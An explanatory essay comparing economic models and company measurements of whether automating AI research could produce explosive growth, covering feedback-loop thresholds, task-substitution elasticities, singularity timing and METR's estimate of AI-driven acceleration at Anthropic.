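The left side measures the strength of the loop, which is the number of doublings of AI labour that result from one doubling of AI labour. Doubling AI labour raises output by w·α_Y doublings at first, and by α_Y doublings once ordinary capital has grown in proportion. If spending on chips is a constant share of output, AI labour then also rises by α_Y doublings, so production has a weight of 1. The same reasoning gives general research a weight of 0.32/0.6, or 0.53.

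With the values in the table, the four weights add up to 7.53. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth accelerates once that share passes 1/7.53, or about 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their paper, gives the same threshold.

The threshold is low mostly because of hardware. Raising the returns to software research from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold only to 12%, and halving them raises it to 14%. Halving the returns to hardware research, as might happen when chips approach physical limits, raises it to 20%. The low threshold therefore depends on chips continuing the fast progress of past decades.

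| Tasks that AI does | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 5% in every sector | 0.38 |
| 8% in every sector | 0.60 |
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All general research, nothing else | 0.53 |
| All production, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 |

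According to the column, a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as one in final goods production. In the simplified condition, that ratio is five, and the ratio between hardware and general research is about ten.

Growth also rises steeply as automation approaches the threshold. In the simplified version, automating 5% of every sector multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1.5, automating 10% multiplies it by 3.6, and automating 12% multiplies it by 9. According to the column, doubling long-run growth takes 8% automation. An economy just below the threshold could therefore end up growing by close to 30% a year without its growth counting as explosive in the paper's sense.

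### Where the six years come from

*Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides from April 2025 by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), opened with a prediction that automating AI research would be enough to set off everything else. The title of the published paper changes the question from whether to when. In the paper's best-known simulation, AI does all software research and also 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

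How much that 5% matters depends on the returns to software research, which are disputed. The 5% adds 0.33 to the strength of the loop, and 0.25 of that comes from hardware.

| Returns to software research | Strength, software research only | Strength with 5% elsewhere | Share needed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 10.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 7.7% |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
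| 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.53 | none |

Ho and Whitfill's company-based estimates are 0.32 with the correction for fixed computing power and 0.96 without it. The correction lowers the estimate too much here, because computing power for experiments would grow with the economy. Even so, anyone who thinks the true figure is near 0.5 should not expect acceleration from 5% automation elsewhere.

The date of a singularity depends on the starting growth rate as well as the strength of the loop. Suppose the growth rate of some quantity rises in proportion to its level to the power of 0.33. The quantity becomes infinite after six years if it starts out growing by 50% a year, but after a century if it starts at 3%, roughly the pace of the world economy. The six-year result therefore needs the fast starting pace of AI progress. According to the column, an economy close to the threshold may take many decades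 to reach a singularity.

### What bottlenecks do to the loop

The column acknowledges that a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling, is a simplification and that bottlenecks matter. If σ is below 1, AI labour has less influence as it becomes more abundant, which the column calls "endogenous dampening".

The effect is large. Take an economy exactly at the threshold, with 13.3% of tasks automated everywhere, and let AI labour grow while automation stands still:

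| σ between tasks | Strength after AI labour triples | Strength after it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With any of the lower values, a loop that barely passes the test at the start fails it long before AI labour has grown tenfold. The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation both leave out bottlenecks, so we can learn little about such an economy from either.

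AI can restore the feedback loop's strength by taking over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on the rate of automation, and can't be determined from the share of tasks automated at one point in time.

### A calibration to seventy years of automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) takes that rate from history. In its model, either people or machines can do each task, and a company automates a task when machines become cheaper than people. The paper sets σ to 0.3, so the tasks that people still do, called weak links, severely limit output.

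The static effects are small. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If machines did half of all human work with infinite productivity and the displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise by just under a fifth. If those workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the gain would be about 48%.

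To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for and summarises sources, to list 150 essential tasks in a sector and judge how far each was automated over the past century. For American private business, the automated share by this measure was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

They infer from these shares that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Without new automation after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been lost. Most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, because weak links would have limited the gains from improving machines at the tasks they already did.

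Jones and Tonetti call the measurement of automation "heroic", and the result is sensitive to it. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the gap in the software sector becomes negative. Changing the much-debated elasticity, σ, to 0.1 lowers the private-business gap only to 2.2 points, and changing it to 0.5 raises the gap to 6.2, so an error in ChatGPT's answers could matter more than the choice of σ.

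### Slow acceleration, then perhaps infinity

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, research improves machines, which leads to more automation, more output and more research. Their research equation has λ = 1 and β = 3, so the returns to research are a third, close to the figure for the American economy above. They assume that each year people get 0.5% better at their tasks, a value they chose by introspection, and the population grows by 1%.

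They run the model with two speeds of progress. One continues the historical pace in private business. The other, which they regard as a break with the past, assumes that machines in every sector improve as fast as those in the computer sector.

| | Like private business | Like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial yearly fall in the human share of tasks | 1.7% | 4% |
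| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Outcome if the human share shrinks towards zero | Growth approaches 19% a year, very slowly | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the private-business case, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2% a year. In the computer case, growth doesn't pass 30% a year until late in the explosion, only about three years before income becomes infinite, according to a one-variable approximation that Jones and Tonetti use for intuition. Under the same approximation, the whole explosion takes 23 years, but in their simulation it takes about 40 because weak links slow it down.

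The figures changed between drafts. The February abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the gap at 5 percentage points or more, but it compared machines with people and other productivity growth combined. The March draft, marked preliminary, gives a gap of at least 3 points over people alone across all sectors. For the fastest scenario, the March draft has growth of 9.6% by 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quoted 13% in July.

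### A threshold inside the range of the data

Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of their loop in one number, Φ (phi). When the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth explodes if Φ is above 1. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth per person is Φ/(1−Φ) times population growth. They get a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers.

The private-business figure is very close to the threshold. With their other inputs held fixed, it depends on the share of income at which capital settles:

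| Capital's long-run share of income | Φ | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.84 | about 5% a year |
| 36% | 0.95 | about 19% a year |
| 38% | 1.01 | explodes |
| 42% | 1.16 | explodes |

Capital's actual share was 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, so the historical data span everything from modest growth to an explosion. (The March draft lists a value for one parameter, μ, that would imply a share of 41% and an explosion. The reported results match the value printed for μ₀ instead, so the two were probably swapped.)

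Whether Φ is above or below the threshold for explosive growth hardly matters this century. If Φ is 1.16 and growth starts at 2%, the one-variable approximation takes about 300 years to reach infinity.

### How fast would automation have to be?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. Bayesian Investor, who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, attributes more of it to automation coming earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

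Jones and Tonetti's own equations make it possible to compare the two explanations. Once capital's share of income has settled, growth per person is

growth in people's productivity + x/(1−σ)

where x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. The second term has the same form as the rising ceiling on research effort in Tadepalli's model. With people improving by 0.5% a year, growth is:

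| x | Human share halves every | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | 41 years | 2.9% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 4% a year | 17 years | 6.2% | 8.5% | 10.8% |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 14.8% | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 29.1% | 40.5% | 51.8% |

At the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 adds two percentage points of growth. Keeping σ at 0.3 and speeding up automation to 20% a year adds 26 points. Someone can fully accept Jones and Tonetti's weak links and still expect explosive growth if the work left to people halves about every three and a half years.

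The two papers are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Their headline results use different values of σ, 1 in one paper and 0.3 in the other, and σ determines what happens if automation stalls. They also differ in the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base it on the past, while Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research from the start. The pace affects growth over the next few decades more than σ does.

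Estimates of the pace of automation differ greatly between sectors. In Tadepalli's baseline, the human share of AI research shrinks by 1.16 log points a year, nearly 70 times the historical rate of 1.7% for private business. Tadepalli's figure comes mostly from software tasks, so it is a poor guide to nursing or construction. The historical rate would also be unreliable if machines will soon be able to do most thinking.

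The table also assumes that there is enough machine capacity for the tasks assigned to machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy invests 20% of output, capital is worth two and a half years' output, and 5% of capital wears out each year, so capital grows by only 3% a year. For 30% growth, machines would have to improve very quickly, or the economy would have to save far more.

### Does automation ever finish?

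In the long run, the tasks that are hardest to automate limit growth. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which 5% of tasks always need people, such as caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks, however good machines become at everything else.

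Output could still rise a great deal first. With σ at 0.3, the formula implies that infinitely productive machines on 95% of tasks raise output only 3.6-fold if displaced workers don't move to the remaining 5%, but 72-fold if everyone does. As with the hundredfold gain at 90% automation, growth could be explosive during this rise if automation is fast.

In Korinek and Suh's 2024 paper on the transition to artificial general intelligence, the outcome depends on how task complexity is distributed. Advances in computing allow machines to automate increasingly complex tasks. If there is a most complex task that people can do, machines eventually automate all tasks, but if the distribution has an infinite tail, some tasks always remain unautomated.

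For example, suppose the computing power available to AI grows 3.2-fold a year. If the hardest human task needs a thousand times as much as today's systems have, machines can do every task in six years. If instead the share of tasks needing more than C units of computing power is proportional to C^(−k) (a Pareto tail), automation never finishes, but the share left to humans shrinks at a steady rate. With k = 0.1, it shrinks by about 12% a year, and output could grow by about 24% a year at σ = 0.5. With k = 0.015, it shrinks by 1.7% a year, the historical rate in private business.

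Korinek and Suh focus mainly on wages. If the distribution of task complexity has a thick enough tail, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If all tasks are automated, wages collapse, and they can fall earlier if automation outpaces capital accumulation. Growth can therefore speed up even as wages collapse, because complete automation removes the last limit that human labour places on output.

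Past data give little basis for choosing between these cases. Jones and Tonetti simulate full automation, a permanent human share of 3% and the case in between, all fitted to the same data since 1950. In the private-business version, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Even a perfect record of past automation would be almost no use for predicting what happens to the last few per cent of tasks.

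### Judgements about three feedback loops

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine which parts of AI development could sustain acceleration once machines run them. Their Forethought report, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes better software, better chip technology and the production of more chips. They base their probabilities on judgement, informed by estimates of returns to research, rather than on a simulation.

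| Loop | Accelerates alone | Accelerates with the loops above it | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | about 50% | About three months to train a new system |
| Chip technology | about 65% | about 75% | Many months to bring in new designs and print enough chips |
| Chip production | about 80% | about 90% | Years to build new factories |

Acceleration here means that each step in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the last. The probabilities apply after AI has fully automated the relevant loop, and they don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles.

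Software has the lowest probability because its returns may be close to 1. Returns for chips are about 5, counting all inputs, including equipment. The report's expected figure is lower for thinking alone and for chips nearer their physical limits, though probably still above 1. No such estimate is necessary for production, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Production accelerates if the robots also get better, unless raw materials become too hard to extract.

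The combined figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. In that case, there would be an 82.5% chance that software or chip technology accelerates without help from the other, before counting cases where they accelerate only together. A combined figure of 75% makes sense only if the same facts, such as a general tendency for returns to research to fall, would weaken both loops.

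The report also estimates how far each loop could go. Better software might multiply effective compute by 10^13 before reaching its limits, chip technology by another 10^6, and chip production by another 10^5, or 10^14 if it used all of the sun's energy. The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Chip production can't first double until someone has built the factories, so even with a 90% chance of eventual acceleration, progress could be no faster than today for several years.

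## How much of each probability comes from the modeller's choices?

Economists can use the same growth model and still get very different probabilities, because they must also choose the ranges of its inputs, how those inputs relate to one another, and which event to count as explosive growth. The effect of each choice is easiest to see in a result simple enough to recalculate by hand.

Tadepalli's efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of draws, is one such result. Efficiency returns are efficiency growth divided by staff growth, so their logarithm is the difference between the logarithms of the two inputs, and the variances of those logarithms add. The log standard deviation is 0.40 for efficiency growth and about 0.17 for staff growth, which gives about 0.43 for the returns. If the returns are roughly log-normal with a median of 1.07, the threshold of 1 is 0.16 log standard deviations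 below the median, and 56% of the distribution lies above it.

The table repeats this approximate calculation with other inputs. Only the first share appears in Tadepalli's paper, and the rest are recalculations.

| Inputs | Median returns | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's own | 1.07 | 56% |
| Research input grows by exactly 1.15 log points a year | 0.80 | 29% |
| Research input grows by 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.93 | 42% |
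| Efficiency growth centred on 1.17, the estimate for running AI | 1.36 | 76% |
| Efficiency growth averaged without the lowest estimate | 1.26 | 70% |
| Efficiency growth averaged on a log scale | 0.83 | 33% |

Each of these rows is defensible. Tadepalli's range for staff growth has a top of 1.15, which is Ho and Whitfill's total for staff and computing power combined. The bottom, 0.64, has no source of its own; Tadepalli chose it to make the range symmetrical around 0.86 on a log scale. Without the lower half of the range, the share falls from 56% to 42%.

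The first and last rows use the same four estimates of efficiency growth, with the same weights. Tadepalli averages the rates themselves, which gives 0.92. Averaging their logarithms gives 0.71, because the lowest estimate, 0.09, is an outlier on a log scale. This choice matters about as much as whether computing power counts as a research input.

A simulation can represent the disagreement between the sources more faithfully by picking one of the four at random, according to its weight, and then drawing a value from that source's range. This gives a share of 57%, almost the same as before. But a sixth of the draws now have practically no chance of exceeding 1, while the other five sixths exceed it about 69% of the time. Two simulations can therefore produce nearly the same share but have very different implications for what better data would reveal.

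### Wider ranges mostly change the extremes

If the log standard deviation of efficiency growth doubles to 0.80, the share of draws with returns above 1 falls only from 56% to 53%. The median is close to 1, so the extra uncertainty spreads draws about equally above and below it. But the share with returns above 2 rises from 7% to 22%.

Davidson's wider range for the limits of software also mainly changed the probability of extreme outcomes. Forecasts of those outcomes therefore depend heavily on how wide a range the modeller considers reasonable, which is often the least documented choice in the model.

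### When inputs move together

In Tadepalli's simulation, the efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws and the capability condition in 85%. If the two were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws. They both hold in 49%, slightly more, because slow staff growth raises both returns.

Even extreme dependence between the inputs couldn't change this figure much if each condition still held in the same share of draws. One condition holds in 56% of draws and the other in 85%, so both must hold in at least 41% (56% + 85% − 100%) and at most 56%. Tadepalli's decision to draw the inputs independently therefore matters less than the average chosen for efficiency growth.

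Dependence between inputs matters more for events that need several inputs to be favourable. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 60% of runs have a limit at least ten years of progress away, and about 30% of those make ten years of progress within a year, which is 18% of all runs. That share would rise to roughly 30% if runs with a fast start and high returns always had a distant limit too, perhaps because the same undiscovered algorithms would account for all three.

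### Constant or falling returns

Davidson and Houlden's simulation has steadily falling returns to research. The table compares it with a rough recalculation that uses the same input ranges but holds r constant until software reaches its limit:

| AI progress within one year | Falling returns (published) | Constant returns (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 30% |

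Three years of progress takes 24 doublings of software, and ten years takes 80. The first few dozen doublings depend mostly on the initial jump in research labour, so the later path of r makes little difference to them. By the 80th doubling, r has fallen a long way in most of the published runs.

### Why σ hardly matters in one model and decides another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, by itself explains only about 2% of the variance in the output of Tadepalli's simulation (a first-order Sobol index of 0.02), but in Whitfill and Wu's model it determines whether an explosion is plausible.

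One reason is that Tadepalli only lets σ vary from 0 to 0.83, which never crosses the threshold of 1. Varying σ within this range still changes capability returns almost sixfold, but the capability condition usually holds anyway. With the other inputs at their baselines, capability returns are 1.35 even at σ = 0. If σ were 1 or more, the capability condition would always hold, but the efficiency condition would still fail in 44% of draws. Extending the range upwards could therefore raise the share of explosions from 49% to 56% at most.

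The other reason is that Tadepalli's σ describes substitution between AI and human researchers, while Whitfill and Wu's describes substitution between researchers and computing power for experiments. No value of Tadepalli's σ can therefore represent a shortage of that computing power.

If the harsher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right, experiments and researchers can hardly replace each other. An explosion on fixed hardware would then require ideas to get easier to find, which Tadepalli's equations rule out, so the share of explosions would be zero whatever the other inputs were.

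### Weighting a model that cannot explode

A reader who is unsure which model is right can take a weighted average. If w is the probability that experiments don't limit progress and Tadepalli's model is adequate, the overall chance of an explosion is

w × 49% + (1 − w) × 0%

This accepts 49% as a probability for the sake of illustration, which Tadepalli does not.

| Weight on the model without explosions | Overall chance of an explosion |
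|---|---|
| 0% | 49% |
| 20% | 39% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% |

No number of extra draws would help to choose between these rows, because the weight comes from outside both models.

Mixing the two models also changes which uncertainty looks most important. With equal weights, the overall chance is 24.5%, and knowing which model is right would remove about 32% of the uncertainty. The Sobol index of efficiency growth would fall from 0.45 to 0.15. Tadepalli concludes that better data on efficiency are the most valuable step towards knowing whether an explosion is plausible. But with equal weights, finding out whether researchers can do without large experiments would remove about twice as much uncertainty as finding out the rate of efficiency growth.

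The zero in the formula's second term applies only to sustained acceleration. Progress can still be very fast for a while when research effort is capped, so a mixture for the chance of three years of progress within one year would need a number well above zero in its place.

### A threshold is not a date

Two people who agree on the model and the distribution of r can still get very different probabilities if they count different events. In Li and colleagues' illustration, r has a log-normal distribution with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, the same as Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision. The chance that r exceeds 1 is 74%, which in the basic equation is also the chance of a finite-time singularity at some date.

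The next table adds deadlines. The first column of results uses the β of 1.01 from the earlier example, and the second uses half that value. In both columns, software initially grows at 0.154 per month and r has the same distribution, so λ changes along with β.

| A singularity occurs | β = 1.01 | β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| At any date | 74% | 74% |
| Within 10 years | 69% | 63% |
| Within 5 years | 63% | 52% |
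| Within 2 years | 47% | 25% |
| Within 1 year | 25% | 5% |

The probability therefore ranges from 5% to 74%, depending on how the question is posed. The choice of β changes the last row fivefold but doesn't affect the first. Since β is harder to estimate than r, the probabilities with short deadlines have the weakest support.

The wait until the singularity is

1/(β × (r − 1) × starting growth rate)

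When β is 1.01, the wait is over ten years for r = 1.05, as in the earlier example, and more than fifty years for r = 1.01. A simulation that checks only the threshold still counts a draw with r = 1.01 as an explosion.

Li and colleagues prove that if r could lie anywhere near 1, the average wait for a singularity is infinite, even among cases in which one is certain. Cases in which r exceeds 1 by between 0.025 and 0.05 are about half as likely as those in which it exceeds 1 by between 0.05 and 0.1, but the wait is twice as long, so they add the same amount to the average. Each time the range is halved again, the new group adds that same amount, and there are infinitely many such groups.

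If r exceeds 1, the median wait in the illustration is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of a wait longer than five years and a 7% chance of one longer than ten. An average date from this kind of simulation would therefore mean very little, because it would depend mostly on how close to 1 the nearest draw of r fell.

### What if ideas arrive at random?

The equations so far treat progress as smooth. Li and colleagues instead model it as separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies software quality by a fixed factor, and the average rate at which improvements arrive rises with software quality to the power λ − β.

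Randomness doesn't move the threshold. A singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whether the improvements are large or small. It does spread out the date, however. For λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the smooth equation has a singularity after 16.7 months, while the random version gives:

| Gain from each improvement | Average date | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
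| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 | almost none |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Small improvements come so often that the short and long waits between them cancel out. If progress depends on a few big breakthroughs, one long wait can delay the singularity, and early breakthroughs can bring it forward. Larger steps therefore make the average date later and a very early date more likely.

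Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. Li and colleagues say that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in the data and depends partly on what a modeller counts as one idea. They describe their figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

In their model, the relative uncertainty of the forecast also stays constant as the singularity approaches, even for an observer who knows every parameter exactly. With doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation of the remaining time is 37% of its average, whether that average is two years or two months.

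### How long does each round take?

Random timing leaves the threshold intact, but a delay in the feedback loop removes the singularity. In Li and colleagues' version with a delay, better software adds to the research workforce only after a company deploys it, while new ideas immediately get harder to find.

With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which is far faster than exponential growth. With the same starting pace as before, a rough numerical solution gives a thousandfold improvement after about 33 months, compared with 15.5 months without the delay.

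Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time" and considers it a neglected part of these models. A singularity requires the trips to get shorter fast enough that their total time is finite. In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so the whole series takes four years. But if the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total time grows without limit and there is no singularity.

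Some real loops are short. An AI system might rewrite the tools around its own model in seconds, while developing a better training method takes months and replacing today's chip-printing technology takes decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they cover only a small part of AI research. The slower loops probably each have some minimum length.

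He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It accelerates as automation shortens each trip, then settles into a much faster exponential once the trips can't get any shorter. Finally, it levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

The 74% chance of a singularity in the earlier illustration falls to zero if trips have any minimum length. The chance of very fast progress falls much less, since Davidson and Houlden found that adding training time for each generation barely changed their results. The probability of a singularity therefore depends much more on the model's equations than does the probability of, say, several years of progress within one year.

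The models also assume that nobody changes how they use the automated workforce. If a company diverts half of it to other work from the start, such as safety research, the singularity in Li and colleagues' version of the basic equation arrives after about 44 months instead of 16.7. To prevent the singularity, the company has to keep increasing the share it diverts. With r at 1.39, diverting 47% of the workforce when software is ten times better and 85% when it is a thousand times better would keep growth exponential. None of the simulations draws the diverted share from a distribution, so their results all depend on one assumption about what companies will choose to do.

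### A forecast from 12,000 years of output

The highest probability comes from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Its model leaves out the details of AI research and is fitted instead to estimates of world output since at least 10,000 BCE. In the model, output follows a random path, and its likely growth depends on its current size. Over this whole period, larger economies have tended to grow faster.

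Given world output in 2019, the model makes an explosion practically inevitable, with a median date of 2047. An explosion here means that output becomes infinite, so annual growth must pass 30% before then. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations give growth of around 3% or less.

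The near-certainty of explosive growth comes largely from the form of the model. When the growth rate rises with the level of output, as in Li and colleagues' version, random shocks mostly affect when explosive growth happens. The long historical record is good evidence that growth has accelerated, but much weaker evidence that the same relationship will hold at levels of output the world has never reached.

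The model's fit to past data also raises doubts about its calibration. Roodman (2026), a later version of the paper, reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the predictions were well calibrated, only about a fifth would. The predicted ranges are probably too wide, or the reconstructed figures for early history are too smooth.

Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and suggests that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades. Adding natural resources to the model removes the infinities, and output can then explode and later collapse. He sees the results mainly as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Vox quotes him as writing that if the historical pattern produced another explosion, AI would be the most plausible channel.

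Averaging Roodman's near-certainty with Tadepalli's 49% would be a mistake because they are probabilities of different things. Roodman's is about world output, with no fixed hardware and no condition about AI, while Tadepalli's is about software progress on a fixed stock of chips. Roodman's data include thousands of years in which a larger economy could support more people, who could then produce more ideas. Tadepalli's data cover about a decade of AI research and contain almost no evidence about that older feedback loop. Someone could accept both results and still expect ordinary economic growth for decades if they think people no longer respond to higher output by having more children and AI won't take their place as a source of ideas.

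## Do measurements at AI companies show a strong enough feedback loop?

Records from the companies that build AI might show whether it is starting to replace people as a source of ideas, which long-run growth data can't show. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with staff and hardware fixed. They work out what the companies would have to measure to answer this and attempt a first estimate from public data.

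They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The strength of the feedback loop is then a product of three numbers, and progress accelerates if it is above 1:

strength = r × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained per log point of software efficiency)

They use 1 for r, the returns to research, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling every year. They use 6.5 for the last number, based on how models' scores rise with training compute. This assumes that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score as much as doubling compute does, by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if each ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have had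 to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on that gain. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. That is a gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9%, per point, which puts the strength of the loop at 0.56. They conclude that progress isn't yet self-sustaining but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

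### How firm is the estimate?

In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The fourfold gain is probably too high, since staff estimated it themselves, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of research. But the paper also lists much higher estimates of efficiency growth than the one it uses. The rows after the first are recalculations that change one input at a time:

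| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| People's work makes up a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |

The last row uses a 2026 estimate of efficiency growth across the whole development process, including the stages after the main training run. With this estimate, the loop is above the threshold, so the conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends on which estimate is right. If people's work makes up only a third of research effort, the result with the 2026 estimate falls back to 0.39.

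A second method estimates the gain per ECI point from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that this gain equals AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by a number that describes how well one better AI system replaces several weaker ones. Older studies estimate that number at 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, AI labour would have to account for 51% of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 even 100% would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows AI labour's actual share. OpenAI has said only that the part of its research compute that runs AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

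The calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models bring in, which pays for more chips. This is already happening at individual companies. On the other hand, AI may speed up only some parts of development. If two necessary processes each use half of the computation, reducing one to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and any further gain has to come from the other.

### Why a share of tasks is not a speed-up

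According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records.

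If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, supervision took no time and nothing else changed, the same research would take 74% as long, so progress would be 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking Claude's results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review by people has become a bottleneck at the company.

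OpenAI's report on research acceleration measures how often its models finish research tasks without human help. They did so for 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This success rate measures reliability and is weak evidence of how much faster OpenAI's research is moving, because an assistant that needs help every 15 minutes can still save a researcher a lot of time.

Neither company's figure gives r, because calculating r requires the growth of both software efficiency and research input. Even a perfect measure of how much AI speeds up research would give only the second of the three numbers in the formula.

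A test by METR comes closer to measuring what AI adds on its own. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, which was based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement in speed. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4%. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. But the models started from a program that was already highly optimised, and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain.

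### What does a doubling of progress imply?

METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. It published this assessment on 5 November 2026, after 11 weeks of access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and that the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

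Anthropic's own published estimates had been below a doubling, at least 1.5 times in one model's documentation and about 1.7 times in the next, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

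A loop below the threshold can also double the pace of progress, so a doubling doesn't show that the loop is above it. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, a loop of constant strength L eventually makes progress 1/(1 − L) times as fast as it would be without AI, so a strength of 0.5 is enough to double the pace permanently. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress 1.72 times as fast, which implies a strength of 0.42. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the increase below half, which implies a strength below 0.31.

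These figures apply only if the pace has settled, and it may not have. A feedback loop above the threshold would also produce a doubling before growth sped up further. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The benchmark index may also overstate progress because it over-represents tasks that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could keep getting faster at such tasks, including improving algorithms, without a similar acceleration in the abilities that most of the economy needs. An explosion in software would then have much less effect on world output.

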